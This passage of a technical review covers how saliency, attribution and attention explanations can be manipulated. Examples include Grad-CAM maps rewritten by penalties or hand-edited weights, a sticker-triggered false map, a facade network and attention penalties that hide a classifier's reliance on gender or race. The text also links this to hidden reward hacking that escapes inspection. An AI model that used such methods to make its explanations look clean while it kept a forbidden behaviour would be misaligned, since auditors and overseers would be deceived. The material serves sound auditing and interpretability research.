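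Heo and colleagues ran the test on one network, a DenseNet121 whose Grad-CAM maps they had manipulated with the top-k penalty. They deleted regions from 10,000 images in three different orders: by the original network's map, by the manipulated network's map, and at random. They recorded both networks' outputs each time.

When deletion followed the original map, the output curves for the two networks were almost identical, so the manipulated network depended on the regions highlighted in that map about as much as the original network did. When deletion followed the manipulated map, both networks' outputs fell more slowly than under random deletion. This would be expected if the manipulated network still relied on the same regions, because the penalty had moved the highlights away from them and deletion therefore reached them late.

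This evidence is good, but one of its two findings is stronger than the other. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) uses toy models to show that the highest and lowest possible AOPC depend on a model's inner workings, so comparing values between models can mislead. The finding that the manipulated network relies on the same regions as the original comes from such a comparison. The comparison is less likely to mislead here than between unrelated networks, because these two differ only by a little gentle training, but the caveat still applies. The finding that the new map is worse than chance avoids this problem because it requires only comparisons within the manipulated network.

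The outputs in this test also seem to be logits, since the curves reach values outside the possible range for differences between probabilities. Logit-based tests can confirm a false map, but that weakness matters little here because this test rejected the map.

The larger limitation is that the test covers one network, one saliency method and one penalty. No comparable test supports the claim that a ResNet50 whose map highlights the image border still relies on the object, although it would be surprising if a network could classify 74% of photographs correctly from their borders. Piland and colleagues omitted deletion tests, arguing that they measure how an explanation responds to altered pixels, whereas the manipulation alters a network's activations. That is a reason not to use deletion to measure how far a map has moved, but the study still needs some test of whether the map is now false.

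They do offer indirect evidence from a seven-class task of telling real irises from printouts, patterned contact lenses and other fakes. They trained five networks with maps pulled towards the regions that human experts had marked, and five with maps pulled towards the border of the picture. The border group averaged 0.977 and the expert group 0.972. The border group would probably have done worse if it had really been classifying irises by the edges of the picture.

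Ross and colleagues had earlier used a similar penalty to change what a network relies on. When a reviewer asked how the new results fit with that work, the authors replied that both outcomes are possible, depending on the training objective and the model's capacity.

### The income classifier

The third reviewer questioned Heo and colleagues' motivating example, in which a lazy developer hides a model's bias instead of removing it. The reviewer asked what the resulting maps would look like and whether sensible-looking maps might mean that the developer had fixed the model after all. Heo and colleagues responded by carrying out the manipulation on the Adult data, a standard collection of census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

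Heo and colleagues trained a network with eight convolutional layers, and LRP gave high scores to race and sex. They then trained it further with a location penalty whose pattern had zeros for those two features. Race and sex disappeared from the map, and accuracy stayed at about 76.8%. They conclude that the developer has fooled the interpretation without resolving the bias.

The experiment shows clearly that the map can be cleaned without reducing accuracy. It is weaker evidence that the bias remained. That claim relies on the deletion test, which was run on photographs with a different network, saliency method and penalty. The unchanged accuracy is also weak evidence of this. About 76% of the people in the Adult data earn $50,000 or less, so a network that predicted this for everyone would be almost as accurate as this one. The network could therefore have stopped using race and sex with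 little change in accuracy.

So the reviewer's question is still partly unanswered for this network. One could settle it by altering race and sex in the test records and counting how many predictions change.

### Writing a false map into the weights

In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) reached a similar result without any training on maps. They edited a VGG-16 network by hand but left its original computation in place, so they did not need a deletion test to know that the edited network still used the same evidence.

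Grad-CAM produces its map by weighting a set of grids by their gradients and adding them up. Viering and colleagues add another grid containing the picture they want displayed. They scale its values up to far exceed those in the other grids and give it a very large gradient, so that it dominates the sum. They use different methods to keep the extra grid from affecting the predictions.

In the simplest edit, every cell of the extra grid holds 100 for every image. The next layer multiplies these values by 100, and a constant in that layer subtracts the total, so the grid contributes nothing. But Grad-CAM still gives the grid an enormous weight, because the gradient measures what would happen if the grid's values changed, and any change would have a huge effect. No input can change those values, so the map is determined by how the network would respond to an internal state that never occurs,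 which is a kind of off-data behaviour.

A second edit puts a smiley face in the grid instead of a constant. In both cases the edited network should compute the same function as the original, and Viering and colleagues attribute the small differences they saw to rounding errors. Like LRP, Grad-CAM therefore lacks implementation invariance.

Anyone who looks at a few of these maps will notice that they are all the same. The third edit avoids this by filling the grid with the output of a small random network applied to the image, so the map varies from picture to picture. The subtraction trick no longer works, since the grid is no longer constant. Instead, they add to every logit the term

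G = ε·mod(c·Σ_j v_j, 1)

where the v_j are the values in the extra grid, ε is 0.01 and c is 10,000. The mod function keeps only the fractional part, so G is a sawtooth that never exceeds 0.01 but rises with a slope of ε·c = 100. It combines two devices from the previous section, a ripple and a function shared by all the logits. Since the same G goes into every logit, the probabilities do not change at all. For the same reason, the version of Grad-CAM that Piland and colleagues built from differences between logits would give the extra grid a weight of zero and recover the original map.

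After the fourth edit, the network shows its ordinary map unless the picture contains a particular sticker, in which case the map highlights the sticker. An inspector would need a picture with the sticker to discover the manipulation. The original network and all four edited ones were 71.6% accurate on the ImageNet validation images.

The edits are easier to find by reading the code than by looking at maps. Viering and colleagues acknowledge that the last three require components that an ordinary VGG-16 lacks. They expected that someone could achieve the same effect within the original architecture, because trained networks contain many redundant weights. The training method of Heo and colleagues does that, but it leaves less certainty about what the network is doing. The hand-edited networks prove that a Grad-CAM map can be false while the evidence the network uses stays the same. Heo and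 colleagues show that adding a penalty during training is enough to bring a standard network to much the same state.

### Why the randomization tests did not protect Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM had passed the weight-randomization test of Adebayo and colleagues, and it also passed their test with shuffled training labels. They trained a network on the shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The network trained on shuffled labels could only guess on new images, so a method that depends on what a network has learned should give different maps for the two. With shuffled labels, Grad-CAM's maps became more disconnected, while those from guided backpropagation changed but still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

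These tests establish that a map changes when the network changes drastically. Resistance to manipulation means that the map stays the same when the network's use of evidence stays the same, and a method can have either property without the other. The first reviewer of Heo and colleagues' paper noted that the complaint behind these tests was that explanations change too little, while the complaint in the paper was that they change too much.

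An edge detector resists manipulation but fails the randomization tests, both for the same reason. It does not use the network, so neither retraining the network nor randomizing its weights can change the detector's output. By contrast, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) reports that uninformative maps made of noise easily score well when researchers use weight randomization to grade explanations. It also argues that such tests may reward a map for changing even when the randomization hardly affects the model's output, which is close to the property that a manipulator exploits.

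Adebayo and colleagues presented the tests as grounds for rejecting a method and did not claim that passing was enough. A 2023 textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, likewise describes weight randomization as a necessary condition. Even a failure may be less decisive than it looks, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the data. On images built to contain several objects, only one of which determines the label, guided backpropagation passed as well as the plain gradient did.

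Viering and colleagues use their result to propose a further sanity check for any explanation method, which is whether someone can change the model so that its explanations change a great deal while its predictions barely move. One successful manipulation is enough to show that Grad-CAM fails this check, but showing that a method passes is much harder. SmoothGrad held up better under the one kind of penalty that Heo and colleagues tried, but a more determined developer could try others.

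## Hiding reliance on a forbidden feature

The penalties on image classifiers moved highlights from one part of a picture to another, but there would have been nothing wrong with the network using the original part. Auditors of hiring or lending models have a more specific concern: that a model uses sex or race and its explanations don't show it. The fairness literature calls this fairwashing, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes the vulnerability of explanations to fairwashing as one of that literature's most significant findings. Hidden reward hacking in a language model has the same form, because the model does something forbidden that doesn't show up when it is inspected.

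To show that a model hides its reliance on a forbidden feature, researchers must show that the feature has dropped out of the explanation and that the model still uses it. The first is easy to show, but the second is harder, and Heo and colleagues did not establish it for their income classifier. Three other studies from 2019 and 2020 tried to establish both.

### Pushing sex down the ranking

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, took trained networks and trained them for 100 more steps on the loss

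L′ = L + (α/n) Σ_i |∂L/∂x_ij|

L is the cross-entropy, x_ij is the value of the sensitive feature j for person i, n is the number of people, and α was 3. The penalty uses the gradient of the loss, and a network cannot lower it by adding the same function to every logit, because that leaves the probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

They tried this on ten combinations of dataset and feature: age, sex and race in both the Adult census data and the COMPAS criminal-justice records; age and marital status in a bank's marketing data; and age and sex in German credit records. The networks had zero to nine hidden layers.

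Although the penalty covers only the plain gradient, the sensitive feature also fell in the rankings of five other explanation methods: gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, an approximation of Shapley values, and LIME, which randomly alters an input many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. On a scale from 0 (most important) to 13 (least important), the mean rank of sex in the Adult training data went from 3.9 to 11.4 under integrated gradients and from 4.4 to 10.6 under LIME. Integrated gradients ranked sex among the top five features for about 4,500 people before the extra training and for about five people afterward. The effect carried over to test data.

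Test accuracy fell by 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points, depending on the dataset and feature. Dimanov and colleagues describe this as little change, but individual predictions changed more than accuracy did, which makes it hard to regard the result as the same model with a different explanation. The share of test predictions that differed from the original network's ranged from 7% on the bank data to 19% on COMPAS. When the sensitive feature was race in COMPAS, 18.4% of predictions changed and accuracy fell by 2.7 points. Because there are only two classes, this means predictions went from right to wrong for about 10.5% of the people and from wrong to right for about 7.8%.

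### Unfair outcomes and continued reliance

Dimanov and colleagues then measured how unfair the networks were, using six standard measures that compare outcomes between groups. Demographic parity, for example, measures whether both groups receive the good outcome equally often, and equal opportunity measures the same thing among only the people who deserve that outcome. After the extra training, some networks were more unfair, some were less unfair, and some had hardly changed. The published paper describes one example in which the original network was more unfair on both demographic parity and equal opportunity. The earlier workshop version describes an example in which the original network was less unfair on both, and its appendix reports that networks with up to five hidden layers consistently became more unfair while deeper ones gave mixed results.

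Even a consistent result would not have shown that the networks still used the feature. In an example from Dimanov and colleagues, a classifier ignores age completely and decides by one other feature. It rejects the only young applicant, who deserved to be accepted, and accepts both of the deserving older ones. This is the worst possible violation of equal opportunity, yet a map that gives age a score of zero is accurate. Measured unfairness is therefore a poor indicator of whether a map is false, although Dimanov's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Deep Learning*, describes fairness as a proxy for this.

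Comparing accuracy gives better evidence. Dimanov and colleagues trained other networks with the sensitive feature set to the same value for everyone. With five hidden layers, the manipulated networks were more accurate than these, which suggests they still got information from the feature. This inference holds only if the comparison networks were about as accurate as networks can be without the feature. One might doubt that for the Adult data, which also record whether someone is a husband or a wife, so losing the sex column should reduce accuracy only slightly.

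A network can keep using a feature even if the gradient of its output with respect to that feature is zero for every person in the data. Suppose sex is coded as x = 0 or 1 and the network's score is 3x² − 2x³. The score is 0 for one sex and 1 for the other, but its derivative, 6x − 6x², is zero at both values. Dimanov and colleagues think something like this happened, with the network staying effectively the same while its derivatives shrank.

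But this trick would not fool integrated gradients. With a baseline of 0, the feature's score for a person with x = 1 is 1, as completeness requires. LIME and Shapley values also depend on how the output responds to larger changes in the input. Dimanov and colleagues present the feature's fall in all six rankings as a sign of how well the manipulation transfers, but the feature would also fall if the networks had really come to use sex less. This must have happened in the networks with no hidden layer. Those networks are linear, so the penalty can lower the gradient only by shrinking the feature's weight or by making the predictions fit the data better. Their plots of the average output against the sensitive feature also showed that a network's response to the feature can change significantly.

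The deeper networks most likely lost some of their reliance on the sensitive feature and kept some. Swapping that feature in people's records and counting the changed decisions would have shown how much they lost and how much they kept, but Dimanov and colleagues did not run this test.

### A second network that dominates the gradients

In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) avoided this ambiguity by leaving the original network unchanged. They took text classifiers built on the 2018 language model BERT, added a smaller network called a facade to each, and summed the outputs of the two networks.

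They trained the facade to give every class equal probability, which makes its predictions uninformative, and to concentrate its gradient on chosen words. These were stop words, such as "the" and "of", in one version and the first word of the text in the other. The two goals are compatible because a function's gradient can be large even when its output stays within a narrow range.

Suppose the original classifier's logits for "positive" and "negative" differ by 4 on a film review, and that this difference has a gradient of 1 for the word "delightful" and 0.1 for "the". The facade's logits differ by 0.05, but that difference has a gradient of 20 for "the". In the combined network the difference is 4.05, which raises the probability of "positive" from 98.2% to 98.3%. The gradient for "the" rises to 20.1, so if these two words made up the whole review, "the" would account for 95% of the map.

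The combined network is a larger but otherwise ordinary BERT that runs on standard code, whereas most of Viering and colleagues' hand edits needed unusual components. The table shows the percentage of inputs whose top-ranked word was a first word or a stop word, before and after Wang and colleagues added the corresponding facade.

| Task | Promoted words | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
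| Sentiment of film reviews | First word | 8.3 → 99.5 | 2.2 → 2.8 |
| | Stop words | 13.9 → 97.2 | 10.0 → 10.0 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | First word | 0.6 → 98.3 | 0.3 → 2.5 |
| | Stop words | 5.1 → 79.2 | 4.0 → 3.9 |
| Question answering | First word | 0.5 → 49.0 | 5.6 → 5.6 |
| | Stop words | 12.1 → 40.8 | 7.9 → 13.6 |
| Profession from a biography | First word | 5.8 → 97.4 | 1.0 → 2.9 |
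| | Stop words | 2.9 → 87.9 | 2.9 → 6.7 |

Accuracy changed by half a point or less, except that the stop-word facade lowered the share of exactly right answers in question answering from 77.0% to 73.4%.

SmoothGrad did nearly as badly as the plain gradient, although it had worked well on images. Averaging gradients over noisy inputs limits a false slope only if the two networks' outputs stay close for all of those inputs. The noise may have been too weak here, or the facade, which was trained only on real sentences, may have produced larger outputs for noisy ones.

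The integrated gradients scores hardly changed. Wang and colleagues credit the method's implementation invariance, but the plain gradient has that property too. Completeness is a better explanation. The facade's output barely changes between the baseline and the text, so its scores must sum to nearly zero.

This protection is limited because completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, and large positive and negative scores can cancel. When Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the original classifier to have small gradients for all words before adding the facade, integrated gradients ranked the first word highest 47.8% of the time on film reviews, but still only 5.6% of the time on the sentence-pair task.

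The biography task is the closest to an audit. The classifier told surgeons from other physicians, and Wang and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data so that gender would be a useful clue. They reused a stop-word facade trained on film reviews. Pronouns such as "he" and "her" had gradient scores 15% above the average word's before the manipulation and 56% below it afterwards. With integrated gradients, their scores rose from 43% above average to 54% above, so an auditor who used that method would still have seen them.

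The main evidence that the combined network still relied on gender is that it contains the whole original classifier, which still determines nearly all predictions. The combined and original networks agreed on 99% of film reviews and 98% of sentence pairs. Wang and colleagues did not report agreement for the biographies, but accuracy fell from 95.85% to 95.53%, a net change of one biography out of 313.

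Another of their experiments checks the saliency map using HotFlip, a procedure that replaces the word with the largest gradient, then the next, until the prediction changes. With the original classifier, one replacement was enough for 31.7% of film reviews. With the first-word facade, 31.4% needed two. HotFlip typically started with the first word, so the need for a second replacement confirms that this word mattered little despite its high score.

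The combined classifier therefore treats gender the same way the original did. Wang and colleagues did not swap the pronouns to measure how much the classifier relied on them, but the data strongly favored using them. The same reasoning applies to a known attack on LIME and Shapley values, which leaves the discriminatory decision procedure unchanged, according to *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026).

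The construction provides much less evidence about what optimization pressure does to a network, because nobody trained the original classifier to hide its reliance on gender. In preliminary experiments, Wang and colleagues penalized the gradients of language classifiers directly, as Heo and colleagues had done with image classifiers, and accuracy fell noticeably.

### Penalizing attention to forbidden words

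Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, did put the penalty into ordinary training, and they had a better way of checking what it did. Their signal was attention. Many text classifiers turn each word into a vector and then take a weighted average of the vectors. The weights, which sum to one, are the attention, and people often read them as a record of which words mattered. The penalty is

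R = −λ log(1 − A)

where A is the total attention on a list of forbidden words. If half the attention falls on those words, the penalty is 0.69λ, and if 1% does, it is 0.01λ.

To find out whether penalized networks still used the forbidden words, Pruthi and colleagues also trained networks on texts without them. A penalized network that does clearly better than these networks must still be using the words. The researchers chose tasks in which the forbidden words matter a great deal. One was the surgeon and physician task, with words that indicate gender forbidden. In another, the network labeled Wikipedia biographies as being about a man or a woman, and the labels came from the pronouns. In a third, the network judged the sentiment of a film review joined to an unrelated Wikipedia sentence. The whole review was forbidden, so the permitted text contained no evidence of its sentiment.

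The table gives test accuracy in percent for BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text word by word. The last column gives the share of attention on the forbidden words before and after the penalty (λ = 1). For BERT, this share is averaged over its parallel sets of attention weights.

| Task | Network | Words removed | Words kept, no penalty | Words kept, penalty | Attention (%) |
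|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | LSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 50.3 → under 0.01 |
| | BERT | 95.0 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 13.9 → under 0.001 |
| Gender | LSTM | 63.3 | 100 | 100 | 96.8 → under 0.000001 |
| | BERT | 72.8 | 100 | 99.9 | 80.8 → under 0.001 |
| Sentiment | LSTM | 49.1 | 76.9 | 61.0 | 77.7 → 0.07 |
| | BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 59.0 → under 0.001 |

The networks in the gender task certainly used the pronouns, because a network that ignored them could not reach 100% accuracy. The margin is smaller in the profession task, but for the LSTM it is still about 170 of the 5,037 test biographies. Pruthi and colleagues saved a version of each network after every pass through the data and, from the versions within 2% of the original accuracy, picked the one with the least attention on forbidden words. This selection favours accurate networks, but it does not explain how a network could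 be accurate while ignoring the pronouns.

They also set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero after training on the gender task, and the penalized LSTM still classified more than 99% of the biographies correctly. As an LSTM reads, each word's vector picks up information from its neighbours, so the network could get a pronoun's gender from the vectors of the words around it.

The simplest network in the study averages the word vectors themselves, so information cannot spread in this way. The penalty had reduced its attention on pronouns to 3.4% or less, but its accuracy still fell to about 50% when Pruthi and colleagues set that attention to zero. The pronouns' vectors had grown much longer during training. Each word contributes its vector multiplied by its attention weight, so a weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 100 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 2.

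How BERT did it is less clear. Pruthi and colleagues blocked information from flowing between forbidden and permitted words, but BERT classifies from a special position at the start of the text, which could still receive information from both. Habacker, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Reproducing Learning to Deceive With Attention-Based Explanations*, point out that the penalty covered only the last layer. Information about gender could therefore have reached the special position through an earlier layer, and an auditor who inspected every layer might have found it.

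Of the three studies, the one by Pruthi and colleagues gives the best evidence that a penalty can clean up a signal while the network still relies on the forbidden feature. Dimanov and colleagues also trained against their signal, but their accuracy comparison is less secure, and their networks changed many more predictions than one would expect if only the map had changed. Wang and colleagues give stronger evidence that the reliance persists, but they assembled their network by hand. The method of Pruthi and colleagues requires a task in which the forbidden feature is nearly indispensable. If using race improved the accuracy of a lender's network by only a tenth of a point, the network could keep using it without anyone noticing a difference in accuracy.

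Habacker and colleagues reproduced the results for every network and every dataset except a set of graduate school reference letters, which the original team withheld for privacy reasons.

### What human readers concluded

Pruthi and colleagues also showed three graduate students the LSTM's predictions on the profession task, with each word highlighted according to the attention it received. For each of 50 biographies, the students said whether they thought gender had influenced the prediction. They said yes for 66% of the predictions when shown the original attention and for none when shown the penalized attention. Both networks used gender and were about 96% accurate.

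The students also rated, from 1 to 4, how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions. The original attention averaged 3.00 and the penalized attention 2.67. A third network, trained with a method from Wiegreffe and Pinter to make its attention as different as possible from the original, got 1.00, the lowest possible score. It usually put all its attention on a single uninformative word. The penalized network still highlighted words such as "medicine", so its explanations were plausible even though they weren't faithful.

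With three readers, the gap between 3.00 and 2.67 amounts to a one-point difference in one person's rating, and Habacker and colleagues left the study out of their replication because it was so small. The drop from 66% to zero is more convincing but unsurprising, since the students had little evidence besides the highlights, which no longer included the gender words.

### When the penalty cost accuracy

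In some of these experiments, the networks lost some or all of their reliance on the forbidden feature. On the sentiment task, the simplest network's attention to the reviews fell from 48.4% to 8.7%, and its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 48.4%, which is no better than guessing. The LSTM's accuracy fell by 16 points on the same task. On the reference letters, where the forbidden items were the applicant's class rank and percentile, the LSTM trained with the penalty predicted admission correctly 74.2% of the time, slightly less often than a network that had never seen those items. Even BERT lost 4 to 6 points of accuracy on the sentiment task in the version that Habacker and colleagues wrote themselves.

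Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the smaller networks had too few parameters to lower the attention and stay accurate. There may be a more specific reason for the simplest network, which gives a word the same vector wherever it appears. This lets it lengthen the vectors of a few pronouns, which are always forbidden. It can't do the same with film reviews, because many of their words also occur in the Wikipedia sentences.

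## Attribution penalties meant to improve the model

Attribution penalties began as a way to correct networks. A classifier can perform well by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. If a saliency map highlights the shortcut, a developer can penalize the shortcut's saliency score during training and hope the network learns to use better features. This worked in some experiments. In others, the map improved but the network's behaviour barely changed, or the behaviour improved without a better map.

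### The original penalty

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained networks on the loss

L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log p_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

Here p_nk is the probability that the network gives to class k for example n, and y_nk is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, so the first term is the cross-entropy. A_nd is 1 if someone has marked feature d of example n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The second term is the attribution penalty, and the third, called weight decay, keeps the weights θ small. The penalty shrinks gradients only on irrelevant features, because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient on a relevant feature should be.

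Ross and colleagues trained a small network that classified 96% of test images correctly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They then put a 4-by-4 grey square in a random corner of every image. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. When the penalty was applied with the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to its level on ordinary MNIST. If the penalty had only hidden the network's use of the squares, test accuracy would have stayed low, so the penalty must have changed what the network used.

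Ross and colleagues also built 5-by-5-pixel images that a network could classify either by whether the four corners had the same colour or by whether the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. Without a penalty, the network always learned the corner rule. When they penalized attribution to the corners, it switched to the top-row rule, and as few as 50 annotated images (0.2% of the data) were enough if every training batch included some of them. When they penalized attribution to both regions, accuracy fell to chance, although they warn that the penalty was heavy enough to make this figure misleading.

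λ₁ is hard to choose because developers usually pick such settings by accuracy on validation data. If those data contain the same shortcut, a network that stops using it will score worse. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the cross-entropy.

### A penalty of zero at the decision boundary

The penalty uses the sum of the log-probabilities over all classes, and this creates a blind spot. Suppose there are two classes, let z be the difference between their logits, and let p be the probability of the first class. The derivative of log p with respect to z is 1 − p, and that of log(1 − p) is −p. The penalized derivative is therefore

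∂/∂x [log p + log(1 − p)] = (1 − 2p) · ∂z/∂x

The penalized derivative is zero at p = 0.5, however strongly the feature x affects the prediction. With K classes, it is K times the difference between the plain average of the logits' gradients and their probability-weighted average, so it is zero whenever all classes are equally likely.

Suppose the lender's network uses race, coded 0 or 1, only to settle borderline cases, where it raises an applicant's predicted probability of repaying from 45% to 55% and so changes the decision from rejection to approval. Since 1 − 2p is 0.1 at 45% and −0.1 at 55%, the squared penalty is about a hundredth of what it would be for the same slope when the outcome is nearly certain. The penalty is therefore weakest for the applicants whose decisions a small change in probability can most easily reverse. It would still be large if the network relied openly on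 race for all applicants, because 1 − 2p approaches 1 in size for confident predictions.

Ross and colleagues chose the sum because it gave slightly more stable results than the log-probability of the predicted class, which performed comparably. A penalty based on the predicted class alone has the opposite weakness, since it fades as the network becomes confident, just as log-probability maps do. Penalizing the gradient of z itself avoids both problems.

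### Skin lesions

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, replaced the gradient with contextual decomposition. This method splits the activations at every layer into a part due to a chosen group of pixels and a part due to everything else, and the final two parts add up to the logits. The penalty pushes the group's part towards a target, which is zero if the group is a shortcut. The penalty therefore acts on the joint contribution of many pixels, whereas a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change.

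Rieger and colleagues ran their main test on 21,654 photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions had a colourful patch beside them and none of the cancerous ones did, so a network could learn to treat a patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. They found the patches automatically by colour and penalized attribution to them. On test images without patches, the AUC, which is the probability that the network ranks a random cancer above a random benign lesion, rose from 0.87 to 0.89. The F1 score, which combines the share of cancers found with the share of cancer predictions that are correct, rose from 0.56 to 0.61. These results were slightly better than those from leaving the patched images out of training (0.88 and 0.59), which suggests that the penalized network learned something from the lesions in those images.

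The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues did much worse here, with an AUC of 0.75. Memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to train it in small batches and try few settings, so this is weak evidence against it. In a second, more telling comparison, they gave each digit in MNIST its own colour and inverted the colours for testing. The unpenalized network and the one with the gradient penalty both got 0.2% right. A digit's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so no mask can separate them. When Rieger and colleagues penalized the contributions of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape, accuracy rose to 31.0%. This is well above the 10% expected from guessing, but the network still misclassified most digits.

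The improvement on skin lesions is real but small, and it did not recur with a different network. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) trained a four-layer convolutional network on the same collection. With the penalty of Rieger and colleagues, accuracy on benign lesions without a patch rose from 55.9% to 72.1%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 62.2%. The average of the two, which measures how well the network tells cancer from benign lesions when there is no patch, stayed at about 67%. Accuracy on benign lesions with a patch also rose, from 96.5% to 98.9%. All three changes would also occur if the network had only become more likely to call any lesion benign, so these figures do not establish that it stopped using the patches.

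### Chest X-rays

In the digit experiments, the location of the shortcut was known. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, asked whether better saliency maps go with better predictions when its location is unknown. For detecting an enlarged heart, they mixed X-rays from two hospital collections so that 90% of the sick patients in the training data came from one collection and 90% of those in the test data came from the other. For detecting pneumonia, they did the same with two views of the chest. They marked the edges of the image as irrelevant in the heart task, and everything outside the boxes that experts had drawn around the signs of disease in the pneumonia task.

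They compared the penalty of Ross and colleagues with GradMask, which penalizes the gradient of the difference between the two logits and so avoids the blind spot. They also tried two methods that do not use saliency. Masking shuffles the irrelevant pixels in every training image. ActDiff, their own method, shows the network both the original and the shuffled image and penalizes differences between its internal activations for the two.

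The table gives the test AUC and the overlap between the input-gradient map and the relevant region, averaged over ten networks each. Overlap is the area the map and the region share divided by the total area they cover together.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ross penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
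| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Masking | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| No correction, shortcut absent from data | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.17 |

GradMask improved the heart maps considerably but recovered only 0.04 of the 0.23 in AUC lost to the shortcut. On pneumonia, its map overlap matched that of a network trained without the shortcut, but its predictions were no better than chance. ActDiff came closest to undoing the damage on pneumonia, but its overlap went down. Without the shortcut, GradMask still raised the overlap on hearts from 0.48 to 0.55, with almost no effect on the predictions.

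Low overlap alongside good predictions could mean that the gradient maps are unfaithful, rather than that the network uses unexpected parts of the image. Viviano and colleagues also made maps by blanking out one square of the image at a time, which tests the network more directly. On pneumonia, these maps gave ActDiff an overlap of 0.04, compared with 0.08 without correction. The researchers suggest that overlap and good predictions are only weakly linked because a shortcut need not have a location. Images from two hospitals may differ in contrast or texture everywhere, including inside the mask, so a network can fully satisfy the penalty and still identify the hospital.

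The Ross penalty's failure is harder to interpret because the penalty hardly changed the maps either. The blind spot may have contributed early in training, when predictions are close to 0.5 and a network can learn the shortcut with almost no penalty. The penalty may also have been too weak. Viviano and colleagues tried values of λ up to 10, whereas Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000, but the two numbers are hard to compare because image size and scaling differed.

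### Flat only at the training points

Even a penalty with no blind spot constrains the gradient only at the training examples. Heo, Piratla and colleagues illustrate this with points on a plane, where they penalized a network's vertical gradient so that it would classify by the horizontal coordinate alone. Without weight decay, the boundary between the classes ran vertically past each training point, as the penalty requires, but curved in between, so the vertical coordinate still affected predictions. With strong weight decay, the boundary straightened. They also prove that for Gaussian processes, a family of models whose smoothness can be set directly, zero slopes at the training points make the model ignore the feature elsewhere only if the model is very smooth.

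Weight decay smooths the network's response to every feature, including the useful ones. On six ImageNet classes with marked backgrounds, the gradient penalty lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%. Heo, Piratla and colleagues therefore penalize the network's behaviour instead of its saliency map. Their method, PGD-Ex, searches for the change to the irrelevant pixels that most damages the prediction, and trains the network to classify the image correctly despite that change.

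They compared the methods on diseased plant leaves, the skin lesions, and a harder version of the decoy digits in which the decoy fills half the image and changes sides. In the plant test, they replaced the background with a uniform colour. The figures are percent accuracy, averaged over three runs. For leaves and lesions, the figures cover only the group of images on which the network did worst.

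| Training | Decoy digits | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 15.1 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 14.5 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| PGD-Ex | 67.6 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| PGD-Ex with gradient penalty | 96.9 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

The lesion results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points for the gradient penalty. The leaf results are therefore stronger evidence that training on altered images works better than penalizing the map.

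Neither method was enough alone on the decoy digits. The median gradient on the decoy half was 0.0023 after the gradient penalty, against 6.7 after a method related to PGD-Ex that bounds the network's output over all permitted alterations. The two networks' accuracies were much closer, at 72.5% and 68.1%, so the first network's small gradient did not mean that it was almost free of the decoy. As a fraction of the gradient on the digit, the decoy gradient was actually larger after the gradient penalty, at 0.26 against 0.05. The penalty had reduced the decoy gradient partly by reducing gradients across the whole image.

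Altering images also has a weakness when the shortcut covers many pixels. Heo, Piratla and colleagues analyse a linear model with D shortcut features that each equal the answer and one genuine feature that equals the answer plus noise of variance 1/K. If training adds random noise of variance 1 to each shortcut feature, the model still gives the shortcuts a combined weight of D/(D + K), because the noise averages out over many features. With K = 10, that weight is 9% for one shortcut feature and 98% for 400.

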